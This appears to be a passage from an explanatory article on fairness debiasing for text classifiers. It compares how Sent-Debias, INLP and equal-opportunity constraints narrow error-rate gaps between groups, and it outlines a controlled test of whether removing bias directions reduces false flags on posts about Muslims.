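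Results for individual professions show that gaps can narrow in different ways. Under the equal opportunity constraint, the gap for nurses shrank from 10.1 points to 0.2, almost entirely because the rate for women fell from 80.5% to 69.9%. The rate for men, who were already worse off, also fell slightly. With INLP, the rate for female comedians rose from 62.3% to 70.6% and the rate for male comedians from 78.3% to 80.1%, which satisfies even the strict version.

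A method can pass the basic test mainly by harming the better-off group. For surgeons, the equal opportunity constraint raised the rate for women from 36.1% to 36.9% and lowered the rate for men from 62.4% to 40.2%. This passes the test because the gap shrank from 26.2 points to 3.3, although nearly all of the reduction came from the lower rate for men.

Zhu and colleagues did not test Sent-Debias, and their test can't be run on the method's published results for toxic comments, tweets and biographies, because the result tables give gaps and overall scores but not each group's rates. When a gap narrowed by a point, readers can't tell whether the worse-off group gained or the other group lost.

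### Where Sent-Debias should help

Sent-Debias takes little compute and doesn't require any author's age, gender or race, which many organisations don't have. Balancing the training data by swapping words did better on toxic comments, but it requires training on a much larger dataset. Sent-Debias can also have only a modest effect on accuracy, which fell by between 0.2 and 1.9 points on three English tasks in tests by Kenneweg and colleagues.

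Sent-Debias should work best when the group word itself causes the error. For example, a filter might wrongly block "Our mosque is holding a bake sale" but allow the same sentence about a church. The two sentences differ only in the word that Sent-Debias is designed to neutralize. If removing the bias direction brings their embeddings close enough together, the filter will treat them the same way.

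The hiring experiments in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* are the best evidence that editing directions can fix such errors. Karvonen and Marks gave language models pairs of résumés that differed only in a cue to race or gender. In some pairs, the only cue was membership of a college's alumni network, such as Morehouse's or Emory's. Morehouse is a historically Black college, and Emory is predominantly white. Editing the race direction reduced the difference in interview rates for these pairs too. Since nothing else differs within a pair, the cue must have caused any consistent difference in the model's decisions. If a model makes the same decision on both versions of every résumé, its error rates for the two groups are also equal, whatever the right decisions are.

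This does not directly support the subtraction in Sent-Debias. When Karvonen and Marks set the component along each direction to zero, as Sent-Debias does, some models stopped working properly. Gemma-3, for example, could no longer give a valid answer.

A fair test of Sent-Debias would start with an ordinary classifier's mistakes. Suppose a hate speech filter wrongly flags 100 harmless posts that mention Muslims. Researchers could replace "Muslims" with "Christians" in each post and run the filter again. If 70 of the posts now pass, the group word is causing most of these errors, and Sent-Debias has something to correct. If only five pass, removing the bias direction is unlikely to help much.

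The researchers would then train the same classifier several times with and several times without the subtraction, keeping everything else the same. They would also need to test removing random directions, to check that any improvement comes from removing the bias direction and not from general damage to the embeddings. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) tested other erasure methods alongside a random control of this kind, which hardly changed the TPR gaps. For Sent-Debias, the result would be convincing if the filter flagged fewer harmless posts about Muslims, still caught as much of the hate speech against them, and did no worse on posts about anyone else.
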